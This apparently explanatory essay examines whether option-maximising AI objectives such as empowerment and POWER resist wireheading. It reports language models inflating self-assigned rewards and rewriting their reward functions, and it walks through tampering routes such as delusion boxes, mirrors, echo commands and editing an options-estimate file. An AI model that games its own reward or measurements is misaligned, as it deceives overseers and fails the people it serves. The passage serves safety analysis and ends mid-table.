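# Option-Maximising Objectives for AI and the Problem of Wireheading

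## What option-based objectives are and why wireheading matters to them

An option-based objective is a goal for an AI system that scores a situation by how many futures are open to some agent, rather than by which future comes about. An agent is anything that acts, such as a robot, a program or a person. A robot with this kind of objective would prefer an unlocked door to a locked one even if nobody meant to go through it. Researchers in robotics and artificial life have worked on such objectives since 2005, and some writers on AI safety now propose using them instead of telling an AI what people value.

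The proposal responds to the difficulty of defining more obvious goals exactly enough to program. Nobody has such a definition of happiness, and it is unclear, for example, whether a sedated person counts as happy. Each item on a list of human values has the same problem. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) note that people still argue in legal cases over what "harm" covers, and that a robot would have even more difficulty interpreting the word because its body and senses are very different from ours.

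A rough definition would do little damage if the machine using it had only a few sensible plans to pick from, but a maximiser searches widely. Suppose each plan's score equals its true worth plus some error. Picking the plan with the top score then selects for error as well as worth, and the largest error among a million plans is likely to be much bigger than the largest among ten. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a paper on learning agents that tamper with their own rewards, cites practical evidence of this from earlier work, in which more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, sometimes with a sudden jump.

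Options look easier to define than happiness. We can tell without a theory of happiness that someone who can reach the kitchen, the telephone and the street has more options than someone locked in a bedroom.

### The basic terms, with a household robot

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, a robot might keep house for one elderly resident. The *state* is the full condition of the flat at one moment, including where the robot is, how much charge it has, which doors are open and whether there is jam under the sofa. The robot receives only *observations*, such as a camera image, which may well not show the jam. Rolling forward and closing the gripper are *actions*. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each situation. The *reward* is a number that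 the robot receives after every step and that its designers built it to maximise. In this example, it ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how clean the floor looks in the camera image.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and the value of a reward that arrives after *k* steps is multiplied by γ^*k*. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value when γ is 0.9 and about 90 per cent when γ is 0.99, so a robot with γ near 1 gives more weight to distant rewards. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a plan or a measure looks. With a ten-step horizon, a robot gains nothing by charging a battery that will last for fifty steps.

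Finally, the *world model* is the robot's internal model of which states follow from which actions. It lets the robot predict that a push would break the vase without actually pushing it. Option-based objectives depend on the world model more than most objectives do, because nearly all the futures they count will never happen. Salge and Polani describe an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff. It would not jump, since the fall would destroy it, but the possibility adds to its score. If the model is wrong about the fall, the count is wrong too. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore describes what such an agent computes as an approximation of its options, which a poor world model can skew.

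### From rats to reward signals

The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment on rats. James Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain wander in an open field, and used a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept going back to wherever it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The review *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022) describes how rats will work tirelessly to trigger the current and will choose it over food and water. Normally a rat's reward signal follows from eating or drinking, but the electrode produces the signal without either.

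In AI, wireheading means getting a high score by manipulating the measurement of success instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts the score to award itself a high reward "by fiat". Similarly, the household robot could tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera.

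Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, work out when this pays. They separate the *implemented* reward, which depends on what the agent observes, from the *intended* reward, which depends on the true state. Vacuuming improves the image by improving the floor. The photograph improves the image directly. Now assume that tampering is possible in every state and always yields the top reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some *r* below 1 on each step. Then:

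- Tampering at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
- One honest step, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ).
- The difference is at least 1 − *r*, which is above zero.

If the cleanest floor the robot can manage scores 0.8, the robot scores at least 0.2 less on every step of housework than it would by tampering. The discount factor does not appear in the result, so the robot tampers regardless of how heavily it discounts future reward.

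That last point depends on the robot being able to tamper without giving up any reward first. Suppose the robot must spend ten steps fetching the tape, with no reward during that time, before it can tamper permanently. Fetching the tape then beats a lifetime of honest cleaning only if γ^10 is larger than 0.8, so the robot cleans at γ = 0.9 but tampers at γ = 0.99. Giving more weight to future reward, which is desirable in a household robot for other reasons, can therefore lead it to tamper despite the delay.

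Africa and Ting also ran an experiment in which two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did a task and then graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an outside check. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, the Llama model that set its own reward gave itself about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. A model with outside rewards and no self-grading reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since models whose grades had no effect also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. A model that set its own reward could get full marks in every round just by awarding them to itself, so the experiment shows that ordinary training finds a very easy exploit but is much weaker evidence about difficult ones.

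*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions, though nobody had trained them to. The rate was below one per cent, and neither of the two kinds of corrective training brought it to zero. The main caveat in the review is that such a training sequence may never arise naturally.

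### Reward hacking, and the two cases of wireheading

Wireheading is easy to confuse with reward hacking, where the measurement works as built but the designer chose the wrong thing to measure. If the household robot is rewarded for each gram of dust it collects, it may empty its bag and vacuum the same dust again. The dust sensor still reads correctly, so a better measure would fix the problem, but it would not fix the photograph on the lens. Africa and Ting think that problem requires systems that cannot get control of their own reward signals.

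The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking in a broad sense. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward hacking" as the umbrella term, with "reward gaming" for exploiting a bad specification and "reward tampering" for interfering with the process that computes the reward. Other authors use "wireheading" for only one kind of tampering, changing the reward function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) follows it, with "input tampering" for feeding the function false inputs. Under that definition, the program with the score sensor would not be wireheading. The broader sense of wireheading suits option-based objectives better, because a count of options can go wrong at the sensors as easily as in the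 code.

The border between reward hacking and wireheading is also not sharp. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They list this as reward hacking, but it seems to fit their own definition of wireheading about as well, since the gripper changed only the camera's view of the object.

The distinction between reward hacking and wireheading still matters here, for a reason that advocates of options tend to overlook. Replacing happiness with options changes the measure, which is what fixes reward hacking, but it is not obvious why this should help with wireheading. Whether it does depends on which of two cases one has in mind.

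In the first case, the AI tampers with its own score. Suppose the household robot's reward is the happiness the resident reports each evening on a scale of one to ten. The robot could edit the file that stores the reports.

In the second case the AI puts the people it serves into a state that scores well but is bad for them. The robot could slip a euphoric drug into the resident's tea. Every instrument in the flat would still work correctly, and the resident would sincerely report a ten, but would be in the position of Olds's rat. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* draws the same parallel with drugs, and uses the term "feedback tampering" for influencing the people whose judgements train the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already called wireheading particularly worrying where a human is part of the reward loop, since the agent then has an incentive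 to coerce or harm that person. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), which quotes that passage, argues further that people can lose agency to an AI that hacks nothing and coerces nobody.

Secure sensors and a locked file would prevent the first case but not the second. An option-based objective seems to do the reverse. A resident too drugged to stand up can reach very few futures, so the tea lowers the score. The online essay *Open-ended ethics of phenomena (a desiderata with universal morality)* makes this point when it says that wireheading "is not increasing the agency of the wire-headed". This is a good argument against the crude drug, but a drug that left the resident able to walk out of the door, with no wish to do so, would be a harder test. The argument has no force against the first case, because a count of options is also a number that the robot has to compute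 from its own sensors and world model.

### Whose options

The drugged tea lowers the score only if the objective counts the resident's options. Many option-based objectives count the agent's own options instead, which leads to very different behaviour. Salge and Polani simulated both. In one scenario, a laser beam blocks a person's way but is harmless to the robot. A robot that maximises the *person's* options moves into the beam when the person approaches it, so that they can get past. It also avoids standing right beside the person, so as not to obstruct them. In another scenario, a safety system switches the robot off whenever it comes too close to a human, which reduces the *robot's* own options to zero. A robot that maximised its own options would therefore avoid people as it would anything else that could take those options away, though nothing in its objective is hostile to them.

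For objectives about other people's options, the *assistant* is the AI that acts, the *user* is the person whose options the assistant is meant to increase, and a *bystander* is anyone else the assistant's actions affect.

The research began with an agent's own options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted to avoid designing a new utility function (a formula for how good each situation is) for every system and task. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, social rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account all give their owner more possible things to do. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value "mobility", the number of moves available. Salge, Glackin and Polani later gave the example of a corkscrew, which is better to own than not, even with no bottle to open. Klyubin and his co-authors turned the idea into a measure called *empowerment*,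 the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry to its own sensors some steps later. They were thinking about evolution and adaptive behaviour, and wireheading played no part in their argument.

Salge and Polani (2017) applied the measure to both the human and the robot, as a rough stand-in for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against harming people. They did not offer it as a complete ethics for robots, and treated this kind of safety as secondary to the robot's job. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, then proposed it as a way to assist people. Most assistants try to infer the user's goal, which works badly when there are many possible goals or when the true one is not among the candidates. Theirs instead increases the user's control over the environment, so it is *goal-agnostic*, meaning it makes no assumption about which goal the user has. They tested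 a less computationally demanding approximation of the measure with human participants on a simulated remote-control task.

By 2022 the debate about AI safety included the much bolder claim that a powerful AI would hardly need to learn human values, because more power helps with almost any long-term goal. Proposals to maximise "optionality" instead of happiness are related, and these do take wireheading into account. *Open-ended ethics of phenomena* lists wireheading and drug addiction among the classic problems of any ethics based on well-being. It proposes that an AI expand the range of action of as many things as possible, including lifeless ones.

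The examples above use the word "options" in several senses, so the claim that an AI which maximises options will not wirehead is too vague to be true or false. To assess it, we need to specify how options are measured, whose options count, and over what period. A household robot that counts the sensor readings it could bring about in the next ten steps has a different objective from one that counts the places where the resident could be in a year. Once the objective is specified, we can check whether any action raises the score without making any new future available to anyone, and whether any top-scoring situation is one in which nobody would want to live.

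## How the number of options is measured

Researchers have proposed four main measures of options: the number of reachable states, empowerment, the entropy of future paths, and POWER. The four mostly agree when each action has only one possible result, but they can differ widely when results depend on chance. An example with three small rooms shows this. The household robot has four actions in each room, and after its first step it stays where it landed.

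- In room A, each action leads to a different state, as in a hallway with four doors and a different room behind each.
- In room B, the actions lead in pairs to two states. The hallway still has four doors, but there are only two rooms behind them.
- In room C, every action leads to one of four states at random, with equal chances. This could be a lift with faulty wiring, which goes to a random floor whichever of its four buttons the robot presses.

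In ordinary language, the robot has four options in room A and two in room B. It has no real options in room C, because every button has the same effect.

### Counting reachable states

The simplest measure is the number of different states the agent could be in after *n* steps. This is 4 in room A, 2 in room B and 4 in room C. The base-2 logarithm converts this number to bits, where one bit is one choice between two alternatives, so the rooms score 2, 1 and 2 bits.

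The count works well in a world without chance. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) uses it to control simulated agents in such a world. The count goes wrong in room C, where the robot could end up on any of four floors but cannot choose which. It gives equal weight to a state the robot can reach whenever it likes and a state it has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching.

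### Empowerment

Empowerment deals with chance by measuring how much the action determines the outcome. The definition starts from *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about a variable *X*, in bits:

H(*X*) = −Σ p(*x*) log₂ p(*x*)

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The *conditional entropy* H(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *Y*. The *mutual information* between the action *A* and the next state *S′* is the difference between the two:

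I(*A*; *S′*) = H(*S′*) − H(*S′*|*A*)

Suppose the robot picks its actions at random and someone outside the room tries to guess where it went. In room A, they start with 2 bits of uncertainty, and learning which door the robot opened removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. In room B, they start with 1 bit and again lose all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. In room C, they start with 2 bits, but learning which button the robot pressed removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0.

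These figures depend on how often the robot takes each action. If it always opened the same door, the mutual information would be 0 even in room A. Klyubin and colleagues therefore took the maximum over every possible way of distributing probability among the actions, which engineers call the *channel capacity*. For sequences of *n* actions, written *Aⁿ*, starting from state *s*:

Empowerment(*s*) = max over p(*aⁿ*) of I(*Aⁿ*; *S* after *n* steps | *s*)

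Suppose that three of four doors lead to the kitchen and one leads to the street. If a robot chooses each door equally often, the mutual information between its choice and where it ends up is 0.81 bits. If it chose the street door half the time, this would rise to 1 bit, the maximum, which would be the same without the two extra kitchen doors. The robot does not have to choose doors this way, since the maximum describes only what its actions could do.

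In the original version of empowerment, *S* is what the agent senses, while in the state version it is the state of the world. If the robot's camera could not distinguish two of the four rooms, the robot's empowerment in room A would drop to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in the original version but stay at 2 bits in the state version.

Most work on empowerment also assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, which makes the calculation easier but can hide real options. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in their 2013 introduction to empowerment, expected the difference to be small in most scenarios, but it can account for all of an agent's control. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two landings at random. On one landing the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the garden, and on the other the doors are reversed. A robot that must choose "left" or "right"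 before it gets out will reach the kitchen half the time either way, so it has 0 bits of empowerment. A robot that can look first has 1 bit.

### The upper limit on empowerment

Empowerment over *n* steps cannot exceed *n* × log₂ |*A*|, where |*A*| is the number of actions available at each step. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also write it as H(*Aⁿ*) − H(*Aⁿ*|*S*). The second term is never negative, so the mutual information is at most H(*Aⁿ*). There are |*A*|ⁿ action sequences, and a variable with that many values has an entropy of at most log₂ |*A*|ⁿ, which equals *n* × log₂ |*A*|. With four actions, the limit is 2 bits for one step and 20 bits for ten. Room A reaches the one-step limit.

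Empowerment also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is often much lower than the limit set by the agent's actions. For example, if an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stand still, its choice of actions over five steps limits its empowerment to 11.6 bits. But on an open floor it can reach only 61 squares in five steps, because going north and then east ends in the same place as going east and then north, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits.

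If an agent has a fixed set of actions and a fixed horizon of *n* steps, rearranging the world can raise its score only up to a limit. Acquiring new ways to act raises that limit, and doubling the number of actions raises it by *n* bits.

Empowerment stops being useful when it is nearly the same everywhere. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent with 100 steps can reach every square from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one place to another. The same happens if an agent can sense a record of all its past actions, since every sequence then produces a different reading. Salge, Glackin and Polani call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", and conclude that an agent needs limits on its senses and powers for empowerment to guide it. The second case also suggests that an agent might raise its empowerment through its sensors alone, by keeping such a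 record.

### The entropy of future paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, came to options from physics. They suggested that adaptive behaviour might arise from a tendency to move towards states with many possible futures. Their measure takes every path that a system could follow from its present state *x*(0) over a time τ, and calculates the entropy of the whole collection:

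S_c = −k_B Σ Pr(path | *x*(0)) ln Pr(path | *x*(0))

When the paths are continuous, the sum becomes an integral. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, converts the result to physical units. A force, F = T_c ∇S_c, then pushes the system in the direction in which S_c rises fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the push. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) gives a simpler reading, in which all available paths are equally likely and the measure amounts to counting them.

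Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated this force on four simple systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. In the third, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed another disc inside. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled an object within reach by pushing down on both ends of a string together. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare the last two results to tool use and cooperation in animals. However, they had set the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. The interesting behaviour also appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough.

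To apply the measure to the three rooms, we have to say how the robot picks its actions. If it picks at random, the entropy of its paths through the states is 2 bits in room A, 1 bit in room B and 2 bits in room C. The faulty lift gets the same score as the four doors because the formula does not distinguish between uncertainty caused by the robot's choices and uncertainty caused by the wiring.

The physical version depends on randomness. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force disappears if the system and its surroundings are deterministic. Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, argues that in any version with discrete time steps, the force is also zero when the noise is the same in every state. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step, so if each step adds the same amount in every state, all starting points score the same. Kappen allows for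 an exception where walls absorb the system. The three-room example avoids this problem because random actions scatter the robot more widely in room A than in room B.

A later proposal counts actions as well as states. According to the *maximum occupancy principle* of Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, an agent should try to produce as wide a variety of actions and states as it can over the long run. The value of a state *s* is

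V(*s*) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(*A*|*sₜ*) + β H(*S′*|*sₜ*, *aₜ*) ) ]

where E is the average over what might happen, γ is the discount factor, and α and β are weights on the variety of actions and on the unpredictability of their results. The authors prove that this form is the only one that meets three conditions: rarer paths must add more, the measure must be smooth, and the value of a path must be the sum of the values of its parts. Dead agents produce no variety, so an agent of this kind avoids death without any separate instruction to survive. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that receive only noisy observations and have to work with beliefs about the state.

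For a single step, this gives 2α bits in rooms A and B and 2α + 2β bits in room C. Rooms A and B score the same because the measure counts four actions as variety even when they lead to only two places. Room C scores highest whenever β is positive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that a negative β would make the measure approximate empowerment. Setting β to −α lowers room C's score to 0, but rooms A and B still score the same.

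### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They were not proposing a goal for an AI. They wanted to prove that, in many environments, keeping options open is the best policy for most of the reward functions an AI might have. (A reward function assigns a reward to each state.) Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

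POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution, and V* is the largest discounted total reward that an agent starting in *s* could collect under R. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent does not choose its starting state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The robot stays where it lands, so if the best available state has reward *m*, it collects γ*m* + γ²*m* + …, which is γ*m*/(1 − γ). The factor in front cancels everything but *m*, so POWER is the average of the best reward the robot can get. The average maximum of *k* such numbers is *k*/(*k* + 1), which gives 4/5 in room A and 2/3 in room B. In room C the robot cannot aim for the best floor, so its average reward is 1/2, the same as in a room with a single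 exit.

POWER does not require a single goal, but it depends heavily on the assumed distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution places all the reward in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win. They give an example with five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that plans perfectly has a POWER of 5/6. If we instead use the best policy the agent knows, POWER is 3/4 for an agent that has found the three easy states and 1/2 for one that acts at random. Goal-attainment power, a more recent measure, is also meant to reflect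 how people behave in practice.

POWER captures some differences in options that empowerment misses. Suppose a resident always passes through one of two middle rooms on the way to one of two end rooms. In the first house, each middle room leads to a different end room. In the second, either middle room leads to either end room. Empowerment is 1 bit in both houses at every horizon, because it depends only on where the resident is at the end of the horizon. But the second house allows four paths and the first only two. Turner and colleagues show that in a case like this POWER is higher in the second house for most distributions of reward. They suggest fixing empowerment by measuring how much the actions determine the whole path.

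### Which measures confuse chance with choice

| Measure | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Path entropy under random action, in bits | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Action-state occupancy for one step, with α = β = 1, in bits | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| POWER with uniform rewards | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The count and the path entropy give the faulty lift and the four doors the same score, and the occupancy measure ranks the lift highest. An AI that maximised any of these three measures for a resident could raise its score by making the resident's life less predictable. Empowerment and POWER both rank the lift lowest.

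In one experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β at zero, the fence was open about half the time, but with β equal to α, the agent left it open almost all the time. The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the pet's freedom raised the agent's score only because the pet's movements were unpredictable, so a machine that rolled dice behind the fence could have had the same effect.

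Empowerment and POWER can also rank situations differently. Suppose an electrician partly repairs the lift, so that it goes to the chosen floor 60 per cent of the time and to a random floor otherwise. Its empowerment is 0.64 bits, well below room B's 1 bit, but its POWER is 0.68, slightly above room B's 0.67. Empowerment falls steeply with noise because channel capacity was designed to measure how much information a noisy line can carry reliably over many uses. POWER measures how well the agent can expect to do. That seems closer to what a resident who wants one particular floor out of the four would care about, since the lift would take them there 70 per cent of the time, while a room B that opened onto only two of those floors would work half the time.

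### Options and curiosity

Curiosity, like a preference for options, makes a system act without an outside reward, and the two are easy to confuse. A curious system gets its reward from surprise or learning, so the reward depends on what the system has already experienced. Salge and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, which depends only on what the agent could do from its present state. A robot that had spent years in room A would find nothing new there, but its empowerment would still be 2 bits.

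The difference is clearest with noise. A system rewarded for failing to predict what it will see may watch television static forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. Static adds nothing to empowerment, because the system's actions do not affect it. More careful versions of curiosity reward learning instead of surprise, so they stop rewarding the system for watching static, but they also stop rewarding it for being in room A.

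Measures of path entropy fall in between, since they reward unpredictability but do not depend on experience. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this with a grid of four rooms. In one noisy room, the agent jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. Raising β made the agent spend more time in that room. Raising γ made it spend less, because a patient agent gave more weight to the risk of dying if it could not reach food, and not because the noise offered no choice.

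Curiosity has a clear advantage over empowerment when an agent has a poor world model. The agent cannot predict what its actions would do in an unexplored place, so that place can look just like a noisy one. Salge and colleagues note that an agent maximising empowerment might then avoid a place that would have given it more control. They see curiosity and empowerment as complementary motives.

### What the early agents did

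The first demonstration of empowerment, by Klyubin and colleagues, used a maze of ten squares by ten. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, and each action always had the same result from a given square, so its five-step empowerment was the logarithm of the number of squares it could reach in five steps. This ranged from 3.46 bits (11 squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares). Squares with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, even though the agent looked only five steps ahead. This link depends on the maze being similar throughout, because a five-step measure doesn't reflect what lies six steps away. For example, with a one-step horizon, an agent in a cell whose walls are just out of reach has the same empowerment as one in an open field.

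Salge and colleagues went on to let agents alter their surroundings, in a world of blocks similar to the game Minecraft. For each action it could take, an agent tried out 1,000 random sequences of fifteen further actions in its world model, and counted the different places where it could end up. It then took the action with the highest count. The researchers gave the same program three different bodies:

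- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and built staircases.
- An agent that could fly removed blocks, which were only obstacles to it.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was. Its count included places at the bottom of holes it could dig, although it could not have climbed out again.

Each of the first two agents produced a world that suited its own body better than the other's.

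The researchers then added lava, which killed any agent next to it. When a stream of lava divided the world, the climbing agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. When lava spread across the surface, agents built small islands, dug caves and sealed them from above, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials. They had no instruction to avoid lava, but a dead agent can reach nothing new, so any action that led to death scored badly. The researchers acknowledge that a penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive, though it would have given it no reason to dig a cave or build a bridge. The agents also had a perfect model of a very small world, which made survival much easier than it would be for a real robot.

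An agent can keep many options open without using them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent that maximised five-step empowerment into a grid of four rooms, where it had to eat to stay alive. It kept returning to the middle of a room after going to the food when its energy ran low. Their own agent, which maximised the variety of its actions, visited all four rooms.

Klyubin and colleagues also tested how an agent's senses affect its empowerment. They placed a box in the middle of an open grid and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position. A fixed box got in the way and lowered empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent could sense it. If the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same everywhere. Adding a sensor for the box's position raised that agent's empowerment near the box, although the sensor did not let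 it do anything new to the world. The state version of the measure would have given the higher figure with or without the sensor.

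## Whether an option-based objective can be wireheaded

When Klyubin and colleagues gave their agent a sensor for the box's position, its empowerment went up although it could do nothing new to the box. An agent that could choose its own sensors could raise its score in the same way. This is awkward for the hope that an AI which maximises options will have no reason to wirehead. Ryo (2023), in the forum post *optionality approach to ethics*, suggests that maximising the number of choices open to people, and not only to people, could solve both wireheading and the difficulty of defining happiness. The post does not set out the reasoning in steps, but it probably runs roughly as follows:

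1. An agent can wirehead only if its score depends on a signal that it can set.
2. A measure of options depends on what someone can do in the world, and not on a signal.
3. Anyone in a tampered state has few options, whether it is a robot with a photograph over its camera or a person on a drug.
4. Therefore an AI that maximises options will not tamper.

The first two statements would be enough for the conclusion if they were true. The third looks like a backup in case they are false, but it works only if the AI scores the tampered state correctly. A robot that can make its own meter read 10 bits will score highly however few options it has. So most of the argument depends on whether a measure of options is independent of any signal.

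### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent would tamper with a signal if they could. They imagined a device, the *delusion box*, that sits between the agent and the world. Every observation passes through the box on its way to the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, something to do in the world and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything at all. They considered four agents:

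- A *reward-maximising* agent receives its reward as part of what it observes. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- A *goal-seeking* agent scores 1 when its observations match a goal, and the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that would count as success.
- A *prediction-seeking* agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something easy to predict.
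- A *knowledge-seeking* agent scores by ruling out possible descriptions of its environment. It learns very little from pictures that it chose itself, so the ideal version does not use the box consistently.

The agents are idealised planners that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau offer arguments about them, not full proofs. The argument about reward is simple to check, however. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box once *P* is above 1/(2 − *r*). For a household robot that averages 0.8 by cleaning, the threshold is 83 per cent. The goal-seeking agent has a much lower threshold. If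 reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and the shortest way to fake it takes three, the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 2^(3 − 10), which is about 0.8 per cent.

None of these agents maximises options, but we can put one that does into the same set-up. Suppose it maximises the original version of empowerment, which depends on what the agent senses, and the box can show any of 1,024 pictures. The agent can then bring about any of 1,024 observations, so its empowerment is 10 bits wherever it is. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so it only has to keep the box within reach, not switch it on. An agent that permanently locked the box on one picture would have an empowerment of 0, because nothing it did could change what it saw.

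The hopeful argument therefore holds for permanent blindness but fails for tampering that gives the agent control of its own inputs. Empowerment is also less robust to such tampering than curiosity. A knowledge-seeking agent learns almost nothing from a picture it chose itself, but such a picture raises sensor-based empowerment.

### Echo commands and mirrors

A real agent could wirehead an option-based objective with something much simpler than a delusion box. Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a safe AI would only need to empower people, but concedes that the original measure of empowerment has this weakness. In a text-only world, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would nearly maximise its empowerment. In a three-dimensional world, a mirror would have much the same effect.

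Suppose the household robot controls a lamp through a terminal that accepts 16 commands. Eight turn the lamp on and eight turn it off, and the robot can sense only the lamp. It can therefore distinguish two outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Now someone changes a setting so that the terminal prints each command on a screen the robot can read. The robot can now distinguish 16 outcomes, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 16, or 4 bits, even though it has no more control over the flat than before. If the screen keeps a record of the last three commands, the robot's empowerment over three steps is 12 bits, compared with 1 bit for the lamp alone.

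The mirror works in the same way. If a robot's arm can take 16 positions but its camera can't see any of them, the robot gets 0 bits from the arm. If it turns to face a mirror, it gets 4 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues might not have seen this as a fault. They wanted a measure that an animal or robot could compute from its own sensors and actions alone, and it is useful for an animal to notice what its arm is doing. But the same feature is clearly a fault in an objective for a powerful AI, because the AI could get a high score by surrounding itself with screens.

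The results could be worse if an assistant maximised the *user's* sensor-based empowerment. A virtual-reality headset that showed a different scene for each of 1,000 gestures would give the resident about 10 bits, probably more than anything the robot could do to the flat. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) compare wireheading to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine and say that a reward-maximising agent would enter it. The machine gives anyone who enters the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. An assistant that maximised this version of empowerment would put the resident into such a machine if it were interactive.

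The standard repair is to measure how actions affect the state of the world instead of the sensors. The robot's arm has 16 positions with or without a mirror, so this measure gives 4 bits in both cases and the robot gains nothing by turning towards the mirror. More generally, an action can reach the sensors only by changing something in the world, and information can be lost along the way but cannot increase. So if the state includes everything that affects the sensors, empowerment measured at the sensors cannot exceed empowerment measured on the state.

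Cannell thinks this repair "largely" avoids the problem. It does not avoid it entirely, because the letters on the terminal's screen are also part of the world. If the description of the state includes them, the 16 commands are worth 4 bits under the state version as well. Typing really does change the screen, so this is no longer tampering, but the effect is worthless and better sensors would not remove it.

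### Judging plans by the current model

A more basic difficulty with the state version is that a robot has no direct access to the state of the world. It has a world model and a program that estimates options from that model, and it might be able to edit both, since they are files on a computer.

Whether it would want to edit them depends on how it judges its plans. Everitt and Hutter contrast two formulas. An agent that maximises reward gives an action *a* the value

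V(*a*) = Σ B(*s*|*a*) B(*r*|*s*) *r*

and an agent that maximises the utility of states gives it the value

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s*|*a*) u(*s*)

Here B(*s*|*a*) is the agent's probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, B(*r*|*s*) is its probability that it then receives reward *r*, and u(*s*) is how good the state is. The reward does not appear in the second formula.

Suppose the resident's front door is jammed, so they can reach only two places, which is 1 bit. The robot could try to free the door. This works 70 per cent of the time and would let the resident reach four places, which is 2 bits. Or the robot could edit the file that holds its estimate, changing the value to 10 bits.

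| Plan | Expected reading, in bits | Expected options according to the model, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Free the door | 1.7 | 1.7 |
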